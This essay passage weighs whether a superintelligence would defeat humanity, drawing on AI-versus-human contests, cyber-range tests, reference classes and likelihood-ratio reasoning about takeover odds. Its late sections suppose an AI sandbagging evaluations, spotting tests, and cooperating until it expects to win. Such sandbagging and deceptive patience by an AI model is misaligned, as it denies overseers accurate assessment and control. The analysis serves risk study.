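Barak and Edelman doubt that AIs will gain a large advantage in long-term strategy, because events are too hard to predict. Forecasting tournaments test part of this claim. Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares the combined forecasts of ten professional forecasters with those of the ten best AI bots. Typical questions ask how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter or whether a company will file to go public by a certain date. In spring 2026 the two groups had 99 questions in common, and the bots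 could not see the professionals' answers.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores for six seasons. A score of zero means the teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means the professionals were more accurate.

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
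| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Both of the 2026 gaps between the averages are small enough to be due to chance. In spring the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots won many of the others by larger margins. Nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot in spring, and four of the ten did in summer.

The bots did not improve over the first four seasons, and someone judging from those seasons alone might have expected them to stay well behind. The sudden change that followed resembles what happened in Go and poker, where forecasters relied on the previous program's results.

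AIs have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that humans took the first two places in spring 2026 and an AI came third. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that by September, AIs had taken first, second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants. Each cup has only about fifty questions, so luck strongly affects who wins. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, argued in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but he writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that they are now close.

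A third comparison is more doubtful. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* is about a benchmark that ranks AIs alongside superforecasters. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, has an interest in disputing the claim of parity. Still, its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reasonably objects that the superforecasters answered one set of questions in mid-2024 and the AIs have since answered different ones.

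That objection doesn't apply to the Metaculus tournaments, where both teams answered the same questions over the same period. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* repeats a claim that the professionals have led there "by a large margin". That was fair until mid-2025, but not in either season of 2026. It also points out that Metaculus's questions are all short-term. This is a more serious limit, because the questions resolve within months and Barak and Edelman's argument concerns plans that take years.

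Forecasting also differs from conflict. People in a war would try to do whatever the AI didn't expect, but Tesla's deliveries don't change because a bot has predicted them. On the other hand, an AI as accurate as a professional team could answer thousands of questions in the time the team needs for one. This speed doesn't raise its tournament score because every team answers the same questions.

### Races, dogfights and Diplomacy

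Drone racing has a clear winner and an opponent who is trying to win. In 2022 Swift, an autonomous drone from the University of Zurich, raced against three champion human pilots, who had a week to practise on the track. Swift won 15 of the 25 races. In eight of its ten losses, it hit the other drone or a gate. The human pilots could often recover from a crash, but Swift had never learned to. In April 2025 an autonomous drone from Delft University of Technology beat three former Drone Racing League champions in a knockout event in Abu Dhabi.

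In August 2020, a program from the company Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights held by DARPA, the US military research agency. Both sides could use only guns, and the program always knew exactly where the pilot's aircraft was, which a real fighter's sensors could not guarantee. It also made head-on attacks that training rules forbid human pilots to make because of the risk of collision. After changing his tactics, the pilot survived longer in the last fight. Five wins out of five support only a true win rate of at least 55%. In 2023, an AI flew a modified F-16 in mock dogfights against a piloted one, but DARPA didn't reveal who won.

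Diplomacy is a board game, but unlike chess or Go it depends on talking to people. Seven players each control a European power in the years before the First World War. They negotiate in private and then move at the same time. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero played 40 online games with 82 people. It averaged 25.8% of the available points per game, more than twice its opponents' average, and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than once.

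The other players in Cicero's Diplomacy games did not know that one of them was an AI. This matters because Diplomacy players can unite against anyone they agree is dangerous. If Cicero's opponents had known what it was and how strong it was, they might have started by forming an alliance against it. Researchers later ran two dozen more games with people and Cicero. They found that it consistently outplayed people but was still limited at deception and persuasion, so its results came mainly from choosing better moves.

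Language models have also played wargames, directing countries through an international crisis. The best-known experiments either have models play each other or compare the models' decisions with those of national security experts who played the same scenario separately. These experiments are useful for studying whether models tend to escalate a crisis, but they don't produce a win rate against people.

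### How close are these contests to a real conflict?

The contests differ in who the opponent is and what the opponent can do. For comparison, the last row of the table describes the decisive contest.

| Contest | Opponent knows it is in a contest | Can adapt | Has AI help | Length | Any means allowed | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Rival persuaders do, listeners don't | Yes | For practice only | About 14 minutes | No | AI ahead by 4 to 8 points |
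| Simulated networks | No human opponent | No people to adapt | No | 15 to 43 hours (medians) | Only inside the network | 12 wins in 12 for the best model |
| Forecasting | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Months | No | About level |
| Drone racing (Swift) | Yes | Yes | No | Under a minute | No | 15 wins in 25 |
| Simulated dogfights | Yes | Yes, between fights | No | Minutes | No | 5 wins in 5 |
| Diplomacy | Not that it faces an AI | Yes | No | Hours | No | More than twice opponents' average score |
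| Language-model wargames | Usually no human opponent | Usually not | No | Varies | No | None |
| The decisive contest | Perhaps | Yes | Probably | Unknown | Yes | None |

No one was defending the hardest network when the perfect record was set on it. But AIs have also succeeded against people who resist, as the dogfight pilot did. The Swift races took place four years before the Zero Energy tests, so they tested a much older kind of system.

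A conflict would also combine these abilities. An AI might need to persuade an employee, break into a network and predict how a government would react, as parts of one plan. Suppose it has an 80% chance of succeeding at each of five independent tasks. A plan that requires all five works 33% of the time, while a plan that requires any one of them works more than 99.9% of the time. Even if we measured each ability perfectly, we couldn't tell which case applies, because that depends on how the conflict is structured and how many chances the AI gets to recover from a failure.

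### Tests that could extend the record

One model failed every attempt against Zero Energy, while its successors succeeded every time. This shows that the newer models are better, but not how the chance of success grows with the size of the advantage. Elo's formula has the same problem when a player wins every game, because no finite rating gap fits a perfect score. AISI could test several models against the same network at several levels of protection, so that many of the pairings had success rates between 20% and 80%. The results would place attackers and defenders on a scale much like the one that links weak chess engines to strong ones.

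A proper contest would also need a security team defending the network, with an AI assistant to help it respond during the attack. Defenders can already get useful help from AI. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how its engineers used leading models to find faults in their own research platform. If the attacker and the assistant could each be one of three generations of model, there would be nine pairings. The results would answer a small version of Lee's question, whether the best AI can beat people advised by the second-best.

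Twenty runs of each pairing would give only a rough estimate, since either side in an even contest would usually win 6 to 14 of them. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 a run, the attacking side of all 180 runs would cost about $30,000. The defenders would cost much more, because each defending position would need a person for 2,700 hours if every run lasted 15 hours.

The same set-up could measure how far skill makes up for a lack of resources. Researchers could cut the attacking model's computing budget, or add people to the defending team, until each side won about half the time. That handicap would be like the knight or rook that a stronger chess player gives up at the start of a game. AISI plans to start some runs outside the network and others inside it. Hackenburg and colleagues have already found one such handicap for persuasion. An AI limited to human speed and length is about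 level with coached debaters.

Longer contests would be harder to arrange but more informative about strategy. Researchers could test Barak and Edelman's scenario of two rival companies with a hundred pairs of small online shops. In each pair, a person with AI advisers would run one shop and AIs alone would run the other, with the same money and a year to trade. Running a shop is very different from fighting a war, but both sides would know they had a rival, adapt to it and use AI. If the AI-run shops won only slightly more often, that would support Barak and Edelman's doubts about long-term decisions, but if they nearly always won, those doubts would be much harder to maintain.

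People should write down their forecasts before any of these contests begins. AISI did this, in effect, for Zero Energy. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The failed prediction was useful because it showed that even the test's designers had misjudged the models.

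A larger exercise could test whether general ability carries over to new contests. Forecasters would see each model's scores on standard benchmarks and estimate its chance of winning a kind of contest that no AI had tried before. One correct guess would mean little, but good forecasts across twenty such contests would show that general ability predicts success in new ones, at least for contests of that size. Poor forecasts would suggest that benchmark scores are a bad guide to how an AI would do in a conflict.

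### What testing cannot reproduce

An AI may behave differently in a test than outside one. Language models can often tell when they are being evaluated, and a model could fail on purpose so that people underestimate it. This makes failures harder to interpret than successes. A model that breaks into a network must have been able to do so under those conditions, but one that doesn't may be unable or unwilling. People also behave differently in tests. A debater competing for £1,000 may try hard, but not as hard as someone who thinks their family's lives depend on the result.

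Realistic tests can also be dangerous, so no responsible researcher could run a contest in which any means were allowed. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) explains that AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations until it had tightened its controls on internet access and started monitoring runs in real time. The Zero Energy models had no internet access, which was sensible but excluded many of the people, tools and computers that an AI could use in a real conflict.

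Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that people can learn from mistakes made before an AI is able to kill everyone, but that a serious mistake after that point would leave nobody to learn from it. Everything people know about AIs will therefore come from systems too weak to win, and it has to hold, on the first attempt, for a system that is strong enough. They compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test thoroughly on the ground but can't retrieve if something goes wrong in space.

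Their main concern is that safety methods that work on weaker AIs may fail on a stronger one. The same problem limits forecasts about who would win. People who beat a series of weaker AIs could not be sure of beating the next one, and an AI's wins in small contests would not guarantee that it could defeat everyone together.

Partial rehearsals can make a first attempt much less uncertain. Two months before the first Moon landing, the crew of Apollo 10 practised almost everything except the landing itself, flying a lunar module to about 15 kilometres above the surface before coming back.

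An AI that expected to lose a conflict with people would have a reason to cooperate until it expected to win. The AIs that people caught and defeated would then be mostly the careless or impatient ones. People could win every conflict they knew about and still lose to a more patient AI, just as KataGo beat everyone until an opponent found the ring attack.

How serious this is depends partly on how quickly AIs improve. If each new model is only slightly stronger than the last, the first one that could defeat humanity would closely resemble models people had already tested, and its chances of winning might be fairly close to even. Large jumps between models would make earlier test results much less useful. The success rate on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest network, rose from zero with GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% of completed runs with GPT-6 Astra.

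## How confident can a forecast be when the contest has never happened?

People often have to forecast something that has no record of its own. An insurer doesn't know how a new customer drives, so it looks at how often similar drivers crash. Forecasters call the set of similar cases a reference class and the frequency of the outcome within it a base rate. They usually start from the base rate and adjust it for anything unusual about the new case.

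Nothing in history closely resembles a conflict between humanity and a superintelligence, but several kinds of event resemble it in some respect. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff collected estimates from such events to ask what share of the resources otherwise available to people a superhuman AI would control within fifty years.

| Reference class | What it measures | Range | Weighted average |
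|---|---|---|---|
| New, more capable species | Share of other species' resources they take | Almost 0 to 50% | 6% |
| Governments and companies | Share of resources they control | 5% to 50% | 20% |
| Major inventions | How often they transform society | 1% to 18% | 14% |
| Automation so far | Projected AI share of the economy | 34% to 69% | 31% |

He gives an overall range of 5% to 60%, with an average of about 16% or 26% depending on the method of averaging. He says these numbers are rough. The weighted average for automation is lower than every number that goes into it, which is impossible for a correct weighted average, so there is probably a mistake in the weights.

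The figures are conditional on superhuman AI having been invented, but not on it opposing people or on any fight taking place. An AI could control a quarter of the world's resources because people had put it in charge of them, so a 25% share is at best a starting point for estimating its chance of winning the decisive contest.

### The answer depends on the class

About half of all large animal species died out soon after humans reached their part of the world, so if the reference class is humans, the base rate for this kind of destruction is 50%. But there are eight species of great ape, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows, only one has driven other species extinct, so the average for great apes is about 6%. For all 450 or so primate species, it is 0.1%. A forecaster who thinks human intelligence is special will prefer the 50%. Carlsmith remarks that chimpanzees are much smarter than mice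 but have never controlled the fate of mice, which supports the lower figures.

Wars seem like a closer comparison, since both sides are trying to win. In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Arreguin-Toft counted 200 wars between 1800 and 2003 in which one side was at least five times as powerful as the other. The stronger side won 71.5% of them.

It isn't obvious whether the AI would count as the stronger or the weaker side. Arreguin-Toft measures power by multiplying a side's population by the size of its armed forces. By that measure, a superintelligence with no citizens or soldiers would be the weaker side, and weaker sides won 28.5% of the wars. Someone who expects intelligence to outweigh armies might call the AI the stronger side and start from a 71.5% chance that it wins. The starting estimate also depends on the period, because the stronger side's share of victories fell from 88% in 1800–49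 to 49% in 1950–99.

Even the results are debatable. The stronger side won 141 of 198 wars in the four half-centuries up to 1999, so the total of 143 in 200 must include the recent invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq as victories, even though the Taliban retook Kabul in 2021. A weaker side can also win a war by outlasting an opponent who is free to leave, as North Vietnam did against the United States, but neither side could leave a fight over control of the future.

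People who expect an AI to win from a weak start often cite the Spanish conquests in the Americas. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with fewer than 200 men. Horses, steel and guns helped the Spanish, but their enemies could still kill them. Both men relied heavily on local allies who wanted the ruling empire gone, and an AI might recruit people in the same way.

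Smallpox and other diseases also killed huge numbers of the Spaniards' opponents. Defenders of the comparison reply that an empire that had lost 90% of its people would still have vastly outnumbered the invaders. It would, but it might also have lost its leaders and its ability to organize a defence, so its power could have fallen by much more than 90%.

The conquests are even less useful as a base rate, because people remember Cortés and Pizarro for winning. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men, and only four survived. Cortés and Pizarro show that a small force can defeat an empire, but a forecaster also needs to know how often such attempts failed.

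Critics call this sort of argument "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep responding with a new class. Freitas-Groff thinks the exercise is still worthwhile, because some classes are more plausible than others and people can see which ones a forecaster needs to reach a high or low number. None of the classes above gives a probability near 99%, so someone that confident must be relying on evidence or arguments beyond the base rate.

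### Can anyone justify a number?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, see a more basic problem than the choice of reference class. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic inductively, deductively or subjectively, and that all three fail for the risk of human extinction from AI. Their argument applies equally well to the decisive contest.

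Insurers estimate a driver's risk inductively, from past accidents. This works when much the same process produces the old cases and the new one. Using a different set of accidents might change the estimate by a fifth, which an insurer can tolerate. But according to Narayanan and Kapoor, forecasters can learn nothing from animal extinctions or the industrial revolution about whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

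A deductive forecast comes from a model of how something works. In one Sherlock Holmes story, a thief is looking for a jewel hidden in one of six busts of Napoleon. Holmes can calculate his exact chance of catching the thief because he knows everything except which bust holds the jewel. Asteroids are a more realistic example. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, and they can estimate how often enormous ones happen from the relation between an impact's energy and its frequency. Contests between AIs and people on single tasks are a little like the small impacts, but nobody knows of a similar relation connecting them to a conflict with all of humanity.

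That leaves subjective judgments, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". Their main evidence is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters said almost zero.

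Such a wide spread is a good reason to distrust the numbers. But we can learn little from them, or from Carlsmith's overall estimate, about who each forecaster thinks would win a conflict.

Some forecasters reply that people make these judgments whether or not they write down a number. Calling a risk "negligible" is also a forecast, and readers will disagree about what it means. Numbers also show how much events change someone's view. If an AI-assisted attack shut down a country's power grid for a day, a person who had put the risk at one in a million might multiply it by ten, while someone who had put it at 10% might hardly change their estimate because they had expected such attacks.

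Forecasters can also do well on events that look unique. In mid-December 2021, the combined forecast on Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. It had reached 70% by 11 February 2022, thirteen days before the invasion. But those forecasters had many earlier wars to draw on and could follow reports of Russian troops massing at the border. Their success is a good reason to write forecasts down, but it doesn't make anyone's probability for the decisive contest accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such forecasts as an academic activity, only to governments using them to justify burdensome restrictions.

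People who expect an AI to win can answer any low base rate by saying that AI is different. *But AI is Different*, a 2026 online essay, complains that this reply can be used to dismiss any comparison. If someone points out that rulers have controlled coerced populations for thousands of years, the reply is that a superintelligence would be more capable and more alien than any slave. If someone identifies a bottleneck, the reply is that a clever enough AI will get around it. Nobody has specified the future system, so people can assume it differs from past cases in whatever way supports their argument.

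This is a fair complaint against anyone who rejects unequal wars as a reference class but still uses the extinction of the mammoths. But some differences are real. One reader of the essay says we shouldn't conclude that AI won't automate all mental work just because electricity, television and phones didn't. Another commenter, a self-described autonomous AI agent, argues that putting AI into a reference class needs as much justification as taking it out of one. A forecaster who says "AI is different" can be more precise by saying how much a particular difference should change the estimate.

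### From 25% to 99%

A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. A forecaster turns the starting probability into odds and multiplies the odds by the ratio. A 25% chance is odds of 1 to 3 and a 99% chance is odds of 99 to 1, so moving from 25% to 99% takes a combined ratio of 99 × 3, or 297.

| Starting point | AI's chance of winning | Ratio needed to reach 99% |
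|---|---|---|
| Low end of the resource estimates | 5% | 1,881 |
| Near their higher average | 25% | 297 |
| Weaker sides in unequal wars | 28.5% | 248 |
| High end of the resource estimates | 60% | 66 |
| Stronger sides in unequal wars | 71.5% | 39 |

The table treats shares of resources as chances of winning, which is a questionable assumption, but it shows how strong the evidence must be to support a confident forecast.

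Most evidence has a much smaller ratio. One example is the finding that AIs out-persuade elite debaters in text. Suppose we would have a 90% chance of seeing this if a superintelligence would defeat humanity, and a 45% chance if it wouldn't, since an AI can be persuasive and still lose a war. The ratio is then 2. Eight ratios of 2 multiply to 256 and nine to 512, so someone starting at 25% would need nine pieces of evidence this strong to pass 99%.

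But forecasters can multiply the ratios only if the pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that once you know whether the claim is true, learning one piece doesn't change the probability of the others. Test results for AIs are unlikely to meet this condition. Suppose AIs with a certain general strength pass each of nine tests 90% of the time, and AIs without it pass each test 10% of the time. Suppose also that the chance of AIs having this strength is 80% if a superintelligence would win and 40% if it wouldn't.

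A single pass then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. Nine passes together establish only that AIs have the general strength, which is twice as likely if the claim is true, so their combined ratio is 2 and the forecaster should move from 25% to 40%. More tests like these could not raise the ratio above 2. Multiplying the ratios of the nine passes, as if they were independent, would give 164 and wrongly move the forecaster to 98%.

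Real results in mathematics, programming and persuasion are similarly limited, because they come from closely related language models and few involved an opponent who was free to stop the AI. Ten more benchmarks of the same sort would probably change the forecast less than one result from a very different kind of contest.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Even a careful calculation can rest on a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied this problem for unlikely disasters, such as the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the world. If a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the chance if the report's argument is sound. The overall chance is:

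P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The overall chance of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

Ord and colleagues note that the same reasoning lowers very high estimates. Suppose an argument, if sound, gives a superintelligence a 99% chance of winning. A forecaster is 80% confident that the argument is sound, and would put the chance of winning at 30% if it isn't. The overall chance is then 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or about 85%. Even if the argument, when sound, made victory certain, the overall chance would be only 86%.

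| Confidence in the argument | 30% chance if it is unsound | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85% | 91% | 97% |
| 95% | 96% | 97% | 99% |
| 99% | 98% | 99% | 99% |

An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion, so the conclusion's probability shouldn't be zero even if the argument fails. The base rate is a natural choice for that probability, since the forecaster would use it without the argument.

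Judging whether 80% is the right level of confidence is harder. Ord and colleagues suggest asking separately whether the underlying theory is good enough, whether the model applies it properly to the case, and whether the calculations are correct. For the decisive contest, the theory might be that better thinking can make up for fewer resources, and the model would describe what the AI and its opponents could do. A forecaster who is 95% sure of the theory, 85% sure of the model given the theory, and 99% sure of the calculations should be about 80% sure of all three together.

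Published science gives some idea of how often experts make mistakes. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found mistakes in roughly 11% of the statistical results, mostly rounding or copying errors. An argument about a kind of conflict nobody has observed is presumably more likely to contain a serious flaw than a typical paper in a top journal.

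The flaw could also be something everyone in the debate has overlooked. *But AI is Different* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on the factions of the Russian Revolution. They argued fiercely about whether Russia followed universal laws of development, but none of them considered factors that Patel thinks mattered far more for economic growth, such as voluntary exchange and how useful knowledge is scattered among many people.

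A second argument can reduce the doubt. If two independent arguments each have an 80% chance of being sound, the chance that both are flawed is 4%, and the 85% above rises to 96%. But many arguments for an AI victory share the premise that problem-solving ability carries over to conflict, so they all fail if that premise is wrong.

### The case for near certainty

People often come across evidence with a likelihood ratio higher than 297. Before a new colleague mentions her birthday, the chance that it is 14 March is about 1 in 365. Once she says that it is, a listener can be at least 99% sure, which takes a likelihood ratio of about 36,000. Her statement is such strong evidence because hardly anyone born on another day would claim that birthday.

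A wide enough gap in capability might be as strong evidence as a track record. No army with tanks and aircraft has ever fought Napoleon's, but we don't need a base rate to know that the modern army would win. At Omdurman in 1898, a British-led army with machine guns and modern artillery killed about 10,000 Sudanese soldiers and lost fewer than 50 of its own. If a superintelligence had a comparable lead over us, a 99% forecast that it would win might be too low.

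However, a lead in weapons doesn't decide every battle. At Isandlwana in 1879, a Zulu army fighting mostly with spears destroyed a British force with rifles and artillery. Britain then sent reinforcements and won the war within months. This supports confidence in one way, since it shows that a side with a large advantage can sometimes lose a battle and still win the war.

A large lead may also give the stronger side many ways to win. Suppose an AI has thirteen independent ways to win, each with a 30% chance of success, and can try them all. The chance that at least one works is 99%, and the forecaster doesn't need to know which one will. This is probably the best argument for high confidence without a track record, and people who accept it therefore aren't much reassured when someone debunks a particular takeover story.

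The weak point is again the assumption that the routes are independent. If there is a 10% chance that something blocks every route at once, such as people noticing the first attempt and switching the AI off, then the AI's overall chance of success can't be higher than 90%. A defender of the argument would say that a real superintelligence wouldn't make an attempt that people could notice and stop, but the first AI to turn against people might not be that capable.

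### Can a good forecaster stand in for a track record?

If an AI has no track record, perhaps we could trust people with a good record of forecasting. A 2022 tournament tested this idea. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI. Four months of discussion barely moved either group, even though they had incentives to share their best arguments.

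By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7% chance, and specialists 24.6%, to the outcomes on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The biggest surprise was the Olympiad, where AIs reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had put the chance of that at 2.3% and specialists at 8.6%.

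The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, so this is only a weak reason to trust the specialists. Both groups expected green hydrogen to be cheaper than it was, and both expected far more carbon capture than there was. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Most importantly, the people who did well on the short-term questions were about as worried about long-term risks as the people who did badly.

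A longer record might not help much. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a number below 1%. Someone would need about a hundred million forecasts from each to have a 95% chance of seeing from their scores that the other is better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. The same is true of high probabilities, so no realistic record could show that a person who gives an AI a 99.9% chance deserves more trust than someone who never goes above 99%.

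Newer surveys contain more underestimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports forecasts made in late 2025 for a benchmark of hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median forecasters expected AIs to complete software tasks of about three and a half hours with 80% reliability by the end of the year. METR reported just over three hours for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed in May.

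People who have been surprised this often should probably expect faster progress on tests. But according to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, although forecasters underestimated benchmark scores, they overestimated the growth of computing power and of the number of relevant publications. All these mistakes concern how quickly the field advances, not who would win a conflict.

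AIs now forecast about as well as the best people on ordinary questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says researchers still need to find out how this skill declines on more unusual ones. In a test about a year earlier, AIs did significantly worse on conditional questions, which are about what would happen if something else happened first. Whether a superintelligence would defeat humanity if the two fought is a conditional question, and a very unusual one. Anyone who asked an AI this question would also have to consider whether the AI had a reason to mislead them.

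### Confidence that humans would win

Someone who is 99% sure that humans would win has the same problem. If they start with a 25% chance for the AI, they need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 33 in humanity's favour. If they start from how often the stronger side wins unequal wars, and count the AI as the stronger side, they need a ratio of 248. Doubts about the argument also lower their confidence. Suppose an argument gives humanity a 99% chance, the forecaster is 80% confident that it is sound, and humanity's chance is 70% if it is not. Humanity's overall chance is then 93%.

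A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asks how, if nobody can reliably forecast extinction from AI, the two authors can be confident that restricting AI development would increase the risk.

People may not need much confidence in a forecast to justify precautions. Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms treat many patients for suspected heart attacks that turn out to be something else, because sending a real case home is much worse. In 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals on the space shuttle *Challenger*'s boosters fail. Managers overruled them, and seven people died. Delaying the launch would have been justified even if disaster was less than 99% likely.

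Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone builds a superintelligence and it turns against humanity. If the superintelligence would win 99% of the time, humanity's chance of losing is 9.9%. At 85% the chance is 8.5%, and at 25% it is 2.5%. All three are far above the one serious accident in ten million flights that Price suggests as a very crude limit on acceptable risk. Raising the initial 10% to 12% would increase the risk more than raising the 85% to 99%.

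The usual objection is that this reasoning lets anyone block anything by describing a big enough disaster, however unlikely. Price thinks this worry is reasonable in general but doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities people give are far from tiny. Narayanan and Kapoor would not accept those probabilities as a reason for restrictions, because they think nobody has justified them.

Price puts the burden of proof on those who want to dismiss the danger, because a mistake could kill billions of people. Narayanan and Kapoor put it on those who want to restrict AI, because a government should not limit people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They recommend policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible. The reader who questioned their confidence agrees, but wants those policies to also work if the risk is high.
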